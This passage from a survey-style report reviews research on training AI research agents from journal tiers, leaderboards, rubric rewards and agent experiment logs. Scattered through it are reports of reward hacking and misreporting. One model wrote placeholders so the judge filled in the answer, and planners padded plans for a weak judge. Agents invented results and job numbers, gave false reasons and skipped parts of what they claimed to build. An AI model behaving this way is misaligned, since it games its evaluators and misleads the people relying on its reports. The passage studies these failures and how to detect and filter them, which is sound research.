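Citations take years to accumulate and depend partly on where a paper appears. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, therefore used the journal's decision to publish as the signal. They sorted journals in eight fields into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited". They reduced each article to a pitch with only its research question and theoretical framing, then fine-tuned small models to predict the tier. The accuracy of the best model in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% for guessing.

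In management, they also asked people to judge the 120 test pitches.

| Judge | Correct tier | Pitches counted |
|---|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model, with four billion parameters | 59.2% | 120 |
| Majority vote of 48 journal editors and board members | 41.6% | 89 without a tie |
| Majority vote of 174 junior researchers | 40.8% | 103 without a tie |
| Average of 11 leading AI models | 31.1% | 120 |

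The small model beat the editors by 17.6 points, but this doesn't mean it has better judgment. The "correct" answer is the tier of the journal that published the article, so an editor who finds a top journal's idea dull is marked wrong. The model was also trained on 4,479 labeled pitches, and the editors had no such practice. The small number of editors rating each pitch, about three, probably doesn't explain the gap, because the majority vote of about 21 junior researchers per pitch was no more accurate.

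The editors agreed moderately on which pitches were better but hardly at all on where to draw the lines between tiers. The leading AI models had trouble with those lines too, and six of the 11 never put a pitch in the lowest tier. They did much better when they only had to pick the better of two pitches. GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 76.0%, and fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1 to 84.3%. Much of the fine-tuned models' lead on the four tiers may therefore come from learning how strict the tiers are. The eight-point gain in comparing pairs is smaller, but it is better evidence of judgment.

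A model could also learn which topics each journal tends to publish, even with journal names removed, since the management articles came from only 19 journals. When Gong, Li and Zhou tested the management version of GPT-4.1 on the other seven fields, whose journals it hadn't trained on, its accuracy fell from 55.0% to an average of 37.9%. Some of what it had learned applied to other fields, but most was specific to management or its journals.

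The fine-tuned models were right 94.6% of the time on average on the tenth of pitches where they were most confident, so an editor could use them to sort the clear cases. Gong, Li and Zhou warn that such models may inherit the journals' bias towards incremental work. A field that used them widely would reinforce its journals' existing preferences.

### Forecasting benchmark scores

Benchmark scores are less a matter of opinion than citations or editors' decisions. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected leaderboards for language tasks from Papers with Code, a website that tracked benchmark results until it shut down. For each leaderboard, a language model described the goal and the competing methods, leaving out their results. The model being trained then had to predict which method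 scored higher in each of 11,488 pairs.

The table gives the accuracy of two versions of Qwen3-8B. The first was trained by supervised fine-tuning and only names the winner. The second was also trained by reinforcement learning and writes out its reasoning before naming the winner. As in Tong and colleagues' main test, an answer counts as correct only if the model picks the right winner in both orders of presentation.

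| Test | Names the winner | Reasons first | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 869 pairs of unseen methods from language leaderboards | 77.1% | 71.4% | 61.1% |
| 705 pairs from other areas, reported in 2024 or later | 45.7% | 49.1% | 46.0% |
| 1,750 pairs that another team had collected | 63.4% | 67.5% | Not tested |

The headline result, 77.1% against GPT-5's 61.1%, comes from a fairly easy setting. The test methods date from the same years as the training methods and often competed on the same leaderboards, so the model could learn which kinds of method tended to win there, an advantage that a researcher with a new idea doesn't have. On newer work in other areas, the trained models did about as well as GPT-5, which is still impressive for a model of this size. The result on the third test suggests that some of the skill transfers.

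Mule and colleagues checked for several shortcuts. Rewording the winning idea made little difference, but most of the trained models favored newer methods on the easiest pairs. They point out that newer methods are often better, which is true of a leaderboard's history but doesn't help a team choose among ideas that are all new.

A leaderboard score depends on both how good the idea is and how well the team tuned its method. If the linked-router researchers had submitted their result before tuning the old router, the leaderboard would show a 2% lead, and a model trained on it would learn that linking routers works better than it does.

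The models also didn't learn to give good reasons from the reward. A model can learn from scores to predict which method won without learning why it won. Partway through training, one version stopped writing any reasoning, and when Mule and colleagues penalized short answers, it repeated the same few sentences. Another justified its choice by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions had no dates.

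### Marking schemes taken from papers

Models trained on citations, journals and leaderboards learn to compare ideas. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to write research plans. One language model extracted a research goal and a draft rubric from each of 6,872 machine learning papers, and another cut each rubric to ten requirements.

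One test goal is to design a method that automatically improves the instructions language models read before using software tools. Some of its requirements restate the goal, such as the requirement that the method work without human help. The planner has to think of other requirements itself, such as a rule for when to stop editing the instructions.

A frozen copy of the original model, Qwen3-30B, marks the plans. It can read the rubric and the planner can't, which makes marking easier than planning. The reward is

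$$r = \frac{\text{requirements met}}{\text{requirements in the rubric}} - \text{penalty}$$

A plan meets a requirement only if the part addressing it also follows seven general guidelines, which rule out faults such as vagueness and needless expense. The score is the share of requirements met, minus 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words. A plan within the limit that meets six of ten requirements scores 0.6.

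Goel and colleagues then had 25 machine learning experts spend 225 hours comparing the trained model's plans with the original model's. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 goals. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons. All three preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original model's for two. The average score rose from 7.3 out of 10 for the original model's plans to 7.9 for the trained model's.

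| Question to the experts | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which investigation is more thorough? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

This is the best evidence from human judges in the four studies, and it shows real progress at planning. But the experts judged plans that nobody carried out. The low feasibility score is a concern because extra experiments take time and compute to run. The linked-router researchers ran out of computing budget in week 11 even with their simpler plan.

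The training records explain part of this weakness. The marks given by the frozen copy kept rising throughout training, but after about 120 steps those given by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, stopped rising with them. The plans had started to include superfluous details, which apparently earned higher marks from the weaker model. The copy's marks for cost improved while Claude's got worse, and the experts' answers on feasibility suggest that Claude's were more accurate. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100. A company training its best model would have no stronger model of its own to do this checking, so it would need experts.

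Judges can fail much more seriously. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model when its idea matched a published abstract that only the judge could read. The model learned to write a placeholder, such as "the answer part", where the idea should have been. The judge filled the gap with an idea of its own, found that it matched the abstract and awarded full marks. Salimi and colleagues tried more than fifty sets of instructions, then had several models debate each verdict. The debate removed every false reward on 177 examples that experts had labeled. But they had used the same examples to choose between judges, so a new trick might still earn a false reward.

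Rubrics also suffer from hindsight leakage, as reconstructed research steps do. One requirement for the tool instructions is a trial-and-error process that imitates how people learn to use tools. That is probably the original paper's method, and an equally good plan that used a different one would lose a mark. The experts considered 84% of the requirements at least necessary for a good plan, so the problem seems limited.

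Goel and colleagues also fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model to imitate solutions that a language model had summarized from the papers. The share of requirements it met fell from 12.0% to 3.4%. With rubric rewards, the same model reached 29.7%. The fine-tuned model copied the summaries' style, including their first word, but ignored requirements stated in the goal. The summaries were vague, so this result doesn't show how well imitating good records would work.

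### Acting on an unexpected result

No example in these four training sets contains a result that arrives in the middle of a project. The planner learns $\pi_\theta(p \mid g)$, a plan $p$ for a goal $g$. The decision in week 6 requires

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid g, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

where $a$ and $o$ stand for decisions and results, as in the history built from Marin's record. Citations and benchmark scores are also outcomes, but in these datasets they are the answers to predict, not evidence that the model learns to act on.

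The researchers could still have described their options in week 6 as separate ideas and used a trained judge to rank them. The ranking might help them choose between developing the router for code and testing a larger model. The judge would have little basis for ranking the option of stopping, because abandoned projects don't have citations, a journal or a place on a leaderboard.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill directly by having models propose experiments on eight machine learning problems. A separate coding agent ran each experiment on one GPU and reported the result, and the model then chose the next experiment. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, outperformed the best human attempts, with a computing-time advantage of 2.3 times (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). In contrast, the 14 models in *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) averaged only about 51% on single decisions in research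 projects. TasteVal may be more forgiving, since a model that chooses a poor experiment can learn from the result and try another.

TasteVal doesn't show how Opus 5.5 acquired this skill, but its scores could in principle serve as rewards for teaching it to other models. Each attempt can use 40 hours of GPU time, though, so a training method that compares eight attempts at a problem would need up to 320 hours for one comparison. Checking which of two papers has more citations takes almost no compute. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback and results that are easy to check. Many research decisions have neither, including whether to spend another six weeks on a router that leads by 0.3%.

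## The experiment records that AI agents produce

AI research agents often have to respond to surprising results mid-project, a skill that citations and rubrics don't teach. The software that runs an agent can save every command and its output. Popular coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already keep session logs on the user's computer. Since April 2026, users have been able to upload these logs unaltered to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets (Hugging Face, *Agent Traces on the Hub*, 2026).

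The best logs also include what the model wrote before it acted. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a dataset of agents working on problems such as drug discovery, each step has a time, a phase (such as "hypothesis" or "revision"), the model's reasoning, the tool it used and the tool's raw output. A history built from such a log has the form

$$h_t = (g, r_1, a_1, o_1, \ldots, r_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

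where $r$ is the stated reason for an action, and the goal $g$, actions $a$ and results $o$ are as before. Marin's record has reasons for some of its decisions, while an agent can write one at every step.

### Many attempts at the same problem

Scientist World, released in November 2026, is a collection of research tasks that AI agents made from 1,000 machine learning papers. *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists* (Lu, Konan and Liu, 2026) describes how one group of agents reproduces a paper's method, decides what would count as an improvement and checks the finished task. Other agents then try to beat the method, some starting from the paper's code and others given only the problem.

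The system commits an agent's files after every turn. It also commits each job with the exact code that ran, and adds the job's log to the same history when the job finishes. Human code histories often lack this link between code and log. Attempts that did worse than the paper stay in the collection.

An average attempt lasts 5.4 hours and includes 25 experiments, 35 commits, 6 revisions of the method and 3.7 revisions of the idea behind it. The collection covers about 6,400 hours, which implies roughly 1,200 attempts and 30,000 experiments.

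All attempts at a task follow the same rules and have the same computing budget, so their results are comparable. To compare results across tasks as well, Lu and colleagues calculate a Frontier-Normalized Improvement:

$$\text{FNI} = \frac{100}{b}\sum_c w_c\,\frac{\delta_c}{\sigma_c}$$

Here $\delta_c$ is the improvement over the paper's method on measure $c$, $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of a fixed group of leading models on that measure, and $w_c$ is the measure's weight. Dividing by $b$, the average size of the group's scores on the task, makes 100 a typical score, while zero means matching the paper's method.

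Suppose the linked-router paper became a task with one measure, accuracy on code. One agent improves the router and raises accuracy by 0.6 points, and another tries a different design that lowers accuracy by 0.2 points. If $\sigma$ is 0.4 and $b$ is 1.2, the first agent scores 125 and the second −42.

ResearchTrails can't supply this kind of comparison. Repeated attempts reduce the selective labels problem, but they still give no results for ideas that every agent ignored. Each attempt also contains about 25 experiments, so comparing whole attempts doesn't show which decision made one do better than another. To find out, someone could restore an attempt to an earlier commit and have an agent make a different choice. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) presents a dataset built for such replays, but the dataset covers mathematical constructions and programming contests, not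 machine learning research.

The outcomes in Scientist World are fairly trustworthy. Agents never see half of the evaluation while they work, and only 5–8% of attempts improved on the visible half but did worse than the paper on the hidden half. Agents beat the paper's method in 84% of attempts that started from its code and 74% of those that started from the problem alone. But many tasks are small versions of the original experiments, so an agent that beats the paper's method on one might not beat it at full size. One paper's image test, for example, was cut to 50 classes.

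### What a failed project looks like

*Camyla* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does research on medical image segmentation, the task of outlining organs or diseased tissue in scans. The system worked on each of 31 datasets twice, for 62 projects in all. It beat the best of 14 existing models in 40 projects and failed to in the other 22.

CamylaTrace-232k, the record of these projects, contains 232,499 events from 2,865 coding sessions and 1,343 files of experiment code. An event can be an instruction, a message, an action with the agent's reasoning, or a result. The published example event includes only a preview of a much longer message, so the logs may not contain the agents' full text.

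The 22 failures used 2,867 GPU-hours and the 40 successes used 2,595. Camyla wrote papers only about its successes, so the papers alone would leave out more than half of the computing. (Failures cost more because Camyla stops starting new proposals once one of them succeeds.)

In one project, Camyla had to outline the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve enters the eye. The score measures overlap with the correct outline, and the best existing model scored 0.714. The table shows some of the trials.

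| Proposal | What the coding agents did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First | Built a new module but left out its central component | 0.684 |
| First | One agent restored the component and used a finer resolution | 0.768 |
| First | A rival agent made two other fixes | 0.675 |
| Second | Reduced the main idea to a single number | 0.565 |
| Second | Fixed a numerical error | 0.783 |
| Third | Replaced an adaptive grid with a fixed one | 0.610 |
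| Third | Built the adaptive grid and made a small fix | 0.819 |

In the first, fourth and sixth rows, the agent hadn't really built what the proposal described. Camyla can detect this because another model compares the code with the proposal after a poor result. Without that comparison, a learner would conclude from these rows that three good ideas had failed.

The second and third rows are unusual because they show what happened when two agents responded differently to the same failure. After the first trial, the diagnosing model made five suggestions, and each agent chose two. Air Street Press wants funders to pay for second-choice experiments like this, and Camyla runs them routinely.

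The final score is less impressive than it looks because the test had only eight images, the improvement was not statistically significant, and Camyla took the best of 33 trials. Of the 40 successes, 12 were not significant on either of the two measures that Gao and colleagues used. A model trained on these labels would learn to treat some lucky results as the product of good decisions.

### One line for each failure

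Some agents record much less. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, released in 2026, has a coding agent repeatedly change a training program, run it and keep the change if the score improves. *Negative Result Repository*, an essay on Shiro Takagi's website, reports that autoresearch runs more than 100 experiments a night and that about 85% of them crash or end with the agent discarding the change. The only record of each failure is one line with a commit identifier, a score, a status and a short description, such as "Switch optimizer from SGD to AdamW".

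The essay also describes a session in which 18 of 21 experiments with a smaller version of the program failed. The agent tried raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1, 0.012, 0.013 and 0.015, and every increase failed. It also tried three ways of making the network bigger, and none worked.

The proposed repository would expand each line into a record of the old and new values of every changed setting, how much worse the result was, the type of failure and a lesson for later experiments. Before each new experiment, the agent could look up similar failures and get a recommendation. Of the 18 failures, 11 brought no improvement, three gave much worse results, two were near misses and two were crashes.

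This could prevent a lot of repetition, but some of the prototype's conclusions are unsound. It puts AdamW's chance of success at zero because one attempt failed. AdamW usually needs a lower learning rate than SGD, so the attempt may have failed only because the agent kept the old rate. The prototype also puts the chance for residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, at zero because the one attempt crashed. A fault in the code probably caused the crash, since residual connections are standard in modern networks. A useful failure record therefore also needs to include the cause of the failure, or at least a note that the cause is unknown. The prototype has not yet guided a live session.

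### Searches that lasted for days

In August 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect published logs of much longer searches. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs of 18 models on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. Each agent had eight GPUs, no internet access, and a starting recipe that needed 3,290 steps to reach the target loss of 3.28. The human record was 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the most promising one after about a day.

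| Model | Steps needed after 24 hours of work | Final result | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| Kimi K2.7 | 3,240 | 3,240 | 7% | 1.6 days |

Two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps after 24 hours, so the early gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 could be chance. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be chance.

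Judging by the logs, the models seem to have differed less in their ideas than in how they tested them. Almost all found the same winning changes, and none invented a fundamentally new method. The weaker models often abandoned a whole family of ideas after one run. Grok 4.5 twice gave up on a useful kind of normalization because of bugs in its own code.

The contest's rules show why one run isn't enough. To claim a record, an agent has to train its recipe eight times and get an average loss below 3.27859. Prime Intellect chose this margin so that a recipe that only just reaches 3.28 would pass by luck about once in a thousand tries. This implies that the standard deviation of a single run is about

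$$\sigma \approx \frac{(3.28 - 3.27859)\sqrt{8}}{3.1} \approx 0.0013$$

and that the difference between two runs of the same recipe has a standard deviation of about 0.0018. Kimi K3 used a simulation to find seemingly better settings for its optimizer, tried them in training and got a loss 0.0021 higher. If it compared single runs with different random starting points, a gap of that size could easily be noise.

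The stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retried failed ideas when the recipe changed. Opus 5 set a personal record by retuning a setting it had tried before. Kimi K3 removed two changes that had produced its previous record, because a later change had made them useless. Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together. These choices show good research judgment, but a list of kept and discarded changes would not show why the models made them.

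### How agent records compare with human ones

The closest comparison between people and agents comes from Kaggle's data science contests. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun et al., 2026) collected 4,465 histories of public notebooks, including each saved version of the code, and compared 430 of these histories with 207 from agents in the same seven contests.

| Record | Made by | Size | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
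| ResearchTrails | NeurIPS authors | 599 projects, 13,271 decisions | Results and most reasons |
| RE-Bench | Experts | 71 attempts, about 570 hours | Most of the experts' thinking |
| Kaggle histories from Yan and colleagues | Contestants | 4,465 histories, 149,483 saved versions | Work done outside the site |
| Scientist World | Agents | About 1,200 attempts, 6,400 hours | The choice of problem |
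| CamylaTrace-232k | Agents | 62 projects, 232,499 events | Later tests and the writing of papers |
| Prime Intellect's logs | Agents | 153 runs, the longest over eight days | Full reasoning of the closed models |

Human records are still larger by at least one measure, since the Kaggle histories contain about five times as many saved versions as Scientist World has experiments. But agent records are more detailed and much easier to extend. A Camyla project cost about $25 in language model fees and used an average of 88 GPU-hours, and no one had to consent to being recorded.

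Agents also write their reasons before they see the results, which avoids the hindsight that distorts human accounts, but the reasons can still be false. Lu and colleagues had to remove invented results and job numbers from the agents' reasoning before training a small model on the logs. Although a reader can catch an invented result by checking the job logs, no log can confirm that an agent chose an experiment for the reason it gave.

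A bigger concern is that agents explore a narrow range of ideas. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) reports eight runs that began with the same model and files but stalled at very different scores, because each run kept refining similar approaches. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a study of one long run, the agent mostly made small changes to its current best design and avoided risks after failures.

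*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) measures how narrow such searches are. The study sorts the methods proposed in ten runs into $K$ families, with $K$ between seven and ten, and calculates

$$E = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log_2 p_i}{\log_2 K}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of nearby proposals in family $i$. If the agents used all the families equally, $E$ would be 1, and if they used only one, it would be 0. It stayed near 0.5 throughout. With eight families, that is about as varied as using three equally and ignoring the rest.

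Mixing models makes agents' ideas only a little more varied. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten hypotheses from ten models amounted to 3.6. Giving agents different specialties may work better. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) found the equivalent of 74 distinct groups of proposals from a team of specialists and 39 from a single generalist. However, the study grouped proposals by their wording, and specialists may describe similar ideas in different words.

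People on Kaggle changed direction, for example by switching to a different kind of model, in 25% of their edits, compared with 9% for Codex and 58% for MLEvolve, an agent that develops many variants in parallel. MLEvolve's changes of direction brought no improvement on average. In 9% of the versions where this was possible, the best human contestants returned to an approach they had set aside, and 78% of those returns ended with a better score than the version they went back to. Codex returned to an earlier approach once, and MLEvolve never did.

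Both agents ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, and had 12 hours, while people had weeks. The best models in Prime Intellect's runs did return to old ideas, so not all agents have this weakness. Anyone collecting agent logs as training data therefore has to consider which agents produced them, because logs from weak agents are full of habits that a good researcher would avoid.

Even the best agent logs contain almost nothing about choosing a problem. People or automated pipelines selected the papers in Scientist World, the medical datasets and the speedrun's target loss before the agents started. Camyla generated its own proposals, but a fixed rule determined when it stopped. None of these agents had to decide, as the linked-router researchers did in week 6, whether the project was worth continuing.

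## Training research agents on agent-made records

AI agents log their research far faster than people do, and several groups now train models on those logs. Most of these groups follow the same steps, shown here with a task based on the linked-router project.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Create a task | Improve a router's accuracy on code within five hours. A program measures the accuracy. |
| Attempt it | An agent makes 100 attempts, and software logs each one. |
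| Score and filter | The program scores every attempt. The 30 that beat the original router stay. |
| Train | A model learns to predict each action in those 30 logs. |
| Repeat | The trained model makes the next 100 attempts. |

The agent that makes the attempts usually runs on a stronger model, called the teacher. The model that trains on them is the student.

The training step is behavior cloning, which needs no reward, but a reward signal has already entered through the filter. If $w_i$ is 1 for an attempt that passed and 0 for one that didn't, the student's objective is

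$$\max_\theta \; \sum_{i} w_i \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta\left(a_t^{i} \mid h_t^{i}\right)$$

Reinforcement learning replaces $w_i$ with the attempt's score relative to the others, which is negative for a below-average attempt.

Companies appear to train models on their agents' logs too. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that AI labs save attempts from earlier reinforcement learning and use them in "mid-training", which continues pretraining on more specialized data.

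### Synthetic tasks and a GPT-5 teacher

Cai and Behl (2026), in *AI Scientist via Synthetic Task Scaling*, automated the whole process up to training. GPT-5 listed 1,000 machine learning topics, then wrote a task and proposed a dataset for each. The pipeline searched Hugging Face for the closest match and dropped the task if it found none. Some tasks, such as simple games, needed no data. GPT-5 then wrote the starter code, including a baseline solution and an evaluation program.

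A GPT-5 agent checked each task by attempting it. If the code crashed, GPT-5 either repaired it using the error messages or rewrote it, up to a fixed number of times. About 500 tasks remained.

GPT-5 was also the teacher, and was meant to make 256 attempts at each task. The filter kept attempts that had at least one successful submission and were no longer than 48,000 tokens. About 34,000 of a possible 128,000 attempts remained, though faults in the computing cluster caused some of the losses.

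This filter is lenient because it doesn't require a submission to beat the baseline. It also can't detect an unfair comparison, so an agent that reported the linked router's 2% lead without tuning the old router would pass.

Cai and Behl tested two student models on MLGym, a set of 13 machine learning tasks in which an agent has 50 rounds to improve a starting solution. Training raised a combined performance score by 9% for Qwen3-4B and 12% for Qwen3-8B. The students beat the untrained 4B model on nine tasks but made no progress on one with more complex starter code. The students hadn't seen the 13 tasks before, but the synthetic tasks they trained on copied MLGym's format. Cai and Behl acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of familiarity with the format and better research skills.

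A later paper, *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), shows more clearly what student models learn. The team built 281 tasks from conference papers and an evaluation platform. In each task, an agent has to train a small language model to do better on a test. Models stronger than the student attempted the tasks, and 324 of their sessions passed the filters. The student, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then took PostTrainBench, which gives an agent ten hours and one GPU to improve one of four models on one of seven tests, making 28 combinations in all.

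| Measure | Student before training | Student after training | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 13.08 | 29.95 | 27.80 |
| Combinations with a completed training run | 15 | 28 | 28 |
| Combinations where the final model improved | 11 | 26 | Not reported |
| Share of training runs that improved the result | 25% | 35% | 21% |

Much of the gain came from getting training to run at all, which takes engineering more than judgment. The last row suggests that the student also chose its experiments better. But GPT-5.5 completed three times as many runs, and improvements get harder to find as a search goes on, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable.

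### Replicating figures from papers

To replicate a paper, an agent has to infer details the paper omits. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained agents to do this in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*. They point out that no model could have learned the process behind the original figures, because nobody recorded it.

The Replica task collection has 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. The 242 training tasks come from machine learning papers, and the 68 test tasks come from papers that apply AI to other sciences. In each task, one results figure is hidden from the agent, which has to reproduce it using the rest of the paper, with a seventh of a GPU and a one-hour limit. The original experiment often needs far more compute, so the agent must design a smaller one that still tests the paper's claim.

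No simple program can score an agent's attempt to recreate a paper's figure, so Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task. It does this without seeing the original figure, which keeps the rubric focused on the claim instead of details such as the range of an axis. The rubric covers how closely the new figure resembles the original, how well it supports the claim, whether the experiment follows the paper, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether the agent was honest. A GPT-5.5 coding agent then spends ten minutes judging the attempt. It can see the original figure and may rerun the code.

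The trained agent, Faraday, is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that can delegate programming to GPT-5.5. It learned by reinforcement learning, with eight attempts at each task. Since an attempt has many turns, the judge also estimated how much each turn contributed. If an attempt's relative score is $\hat{A}$, each token in turn $k$ gets

$$u_k \hat{A}, \qquad \text{with} \quad \sum_k u_k n_k = \sum_k n_k$$

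where $u_k$ is the turn's weight and $n_k$ its number of tokens. Three turns of 100, 100 and 200 tokens could have weights of 2, 1 and 0.5. A token in the first turn would then count four times as much as one in the last, while the total stays at 400. When Falck and colleagues removed these weights late in training, performance collapsed after about 50 steps.

On the test tasks, Faraday scored 6% higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and 8% higher than GPT-5.5 on average, and beat both on 60% of tasks. Twenty-four rounds of automatic improvements to GPT-5.5's prompt barely narrowed the gap, so better instructions don't explain Faraday's lead. Faraday also beat GPT-5.5 on 19 of 20 tasks altered to use a different dataset or a different claim.

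One task shows the kind of decision Faraday learned to make. The paper described training a network to produce precisely timed signals, but in Faraday's attempt the training failed. The coding agent began setting the network's values by hand to produce the right output. Faraday stopped the agent and found a way to train the network properly.

The judge is the weakest part of the evidence. On ten tasks chosen because two versions of the judge disagreed, its rankings had a correlation of only 0.19 with those of human experts, where 1 means identical rankings. The correlation between two experts was not much higher, at 0.30. In a separate test, experts preferred Faraday's work to both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases, but the judge had put Faraday well ahead in all of these cases. Faraday had also trained on this judge's scores and its rivals hadn't, so part of its lead may come from learning what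 the judge scores highly.

### Higher averages without better ideas

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by running every idea and using the measured result as the reward. One task was to get the lowest loss from a small language model in 25 minutes of training, and the other was to improve a model's accuracy in mathematics. They compared two ways of learning from the results.

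Evolutionary search leaves the model unchanged and puts earlier ideas in its prompt. At first, half of each new batch combined ideas that had beaten the baseline and the other half had to be completely new, but the share of combinations grew over time. Within ten rounds, the search raised accuracy in mathematics from 48.0% to 69.4%, just above the best student result in a Stanford class, 68.8%. It also cut the time to reach the nanoGPT speedrun's target loss from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, although the human record was 2.1 minutes.

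Reinforcement learning changed the model itself, Qwen3-30B. Each idea's reward was its accuracy on the mathematics task or, for the pretraining task, 1 divided by its loss. Ideas that failed to run received a reward of zero.

| Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward, mathematics | 0.253 | 0.343 |
| Average reward, pretraining | 0.194 | 0.246 |
| Best reward in each batch, both tasks | – | No clear improvement |
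| Pretraining ideas that were one of two common ones | 51 of 128 | 119 of 128 |

The two common ideas were to replace one standard kind of normalization with another and to average saved versions of a model. Both are easy to code. The model proposing the ideas also wrote less reasoning before each one, probably because longer reasoning led to complicated ideas that failed to run more often.

The model may have learned little more than to avoid crashes. The pretraining baseline's loss of 3.255 gives a reward of about 0.31. If every idea that ran had only matched the baseline, the average reward would be 0.194 if 63% of ideas ran and 0.246 if 80% did, so the average could rise without any better ideas.

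Researchers usually care more about the best idea than the average one. Suppose a safe change always scores 0.31, while a bold one scores 0.33 when it works but crashes nine times in ten, scoring 0. The bold change averages only 0.033, so training would soon teach an agent to avoid it. Yet in 20 attempts, it has an 88% chance of working at least once, and one success would beat every safe attempt.

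Si and colleagues tried three remedies: showing the model earlier ideas, rewarding length and penalizing similarity. None clearly helped in the first rounds, so they stopped the trials early. Their results don't prove that search is better than reinforcement learning, because the search used Claude 4.5 models and GPT-5, which are stronger than the Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning. Only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search continued.

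Filtering can narrow a model's ideas in the same way. If safe ideas pass the filter twice as often as bold ones, a model that starts with equal numbers of each would propose safe ideas 94% of the time after four rounds. The agents in earlier logs already explored a narrow range of ideas, and training on their successes could narrow it further.

Few groups have repeated the loop enough times to see whether this happens. In *DiscoveryRSI*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran two rounds on life-science hypotheses. An automated quality score rose from 4.86 to 5.39, and 6.3% of the trained model's hypotheses had useful links to research published after its training data ended, compared with 2.5% for GPT-6. The share of episodes in which the model developed or repaired an existing hypothesis also rose, from 77.5% to 91.7%. This increase could be useful persistence or an early sign of narrowing.

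### Habits inherited from the teacher

A student model can learn only from the teacher sessions that the filter keeps. In Gao and colleagues' data, no session used a larger model to write training examples, so the student never learned this strategy, even though large gains on a test of open-ended questions often depend on it. The teachers also attempted many hard mathematics tasks but rarely improved the scores. The filter therefore removed most of those sessions, and the student stayed weak at competition mathematics.

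But filters can also remove bad habits. The teachers often trained on tiny datasets, left out the setting that tells a model when to stop writing, or tried one recipe after another without checking what went wrong. Gao and colleagues warned the teachers about these faults, which reduced the share of attempts with too little data from 22% to 3%. They then removed the sessions that still showed such faults.

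They compared this behavior filter with an outcome filter, which requires the final model to improve, on a smaller version of PostTrainBench.

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 5.80 |
| Sessions that passed the outcome filter | 26.13 |
| Sessions that passed the behavior filter | 30.66 |
| Sessions that passed both | 53.29 |

This test had only 12 combinations, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the advantage of using both filters is large. On the full benchmark, the student slightly outscored GLM-5.2, a model that Gao and colleagues describe as stronger than the student's teachers. A student can therefore avoid its teacher's faults if somebody has noticed them, but the behavior filter would not catch a habit that everybody considers normal, such as the chemistry students' preference for pH 8.

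*Meta-Task* (2026) also found that selecting attempts by success alone is not strict enough. On command-line tasks, a student model trained on 3,221 successful attempts approved by an LLM judge scored 3.3 points higher than one trained on 5,004 successful attempts without that check. Many of the rejected attempts used shortcuts, because files in the task gave away too much of the answer.

Reinforcement learning frees a student from copying a teacher's attempts, but it can pick up the preferences of its judge instead.

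### Work that is quick to score

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, found direct evidence that training can favor quick work. Their agent wrote programs for Kaggle contests, and many machines ran the programs in parallel. In one contest, the programs' running time fell sharply during training until the agent settled on a simple method that took less than a second, even though slower programs scored better.

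This happened because quick programs return more results. Suppose half the machines run one-minute programs and the other half run ten-minute ones. In an hour, a machine in the first half returns 60 results and a machine in the second returns six, so the model learns ten times as much from the quick programs. Slow ones are also more likely to run out of time. Yang and colleagues fixed the imbalance by multiplying each update by the program's running time:

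$$\Delta t \cdot \hat{A} \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

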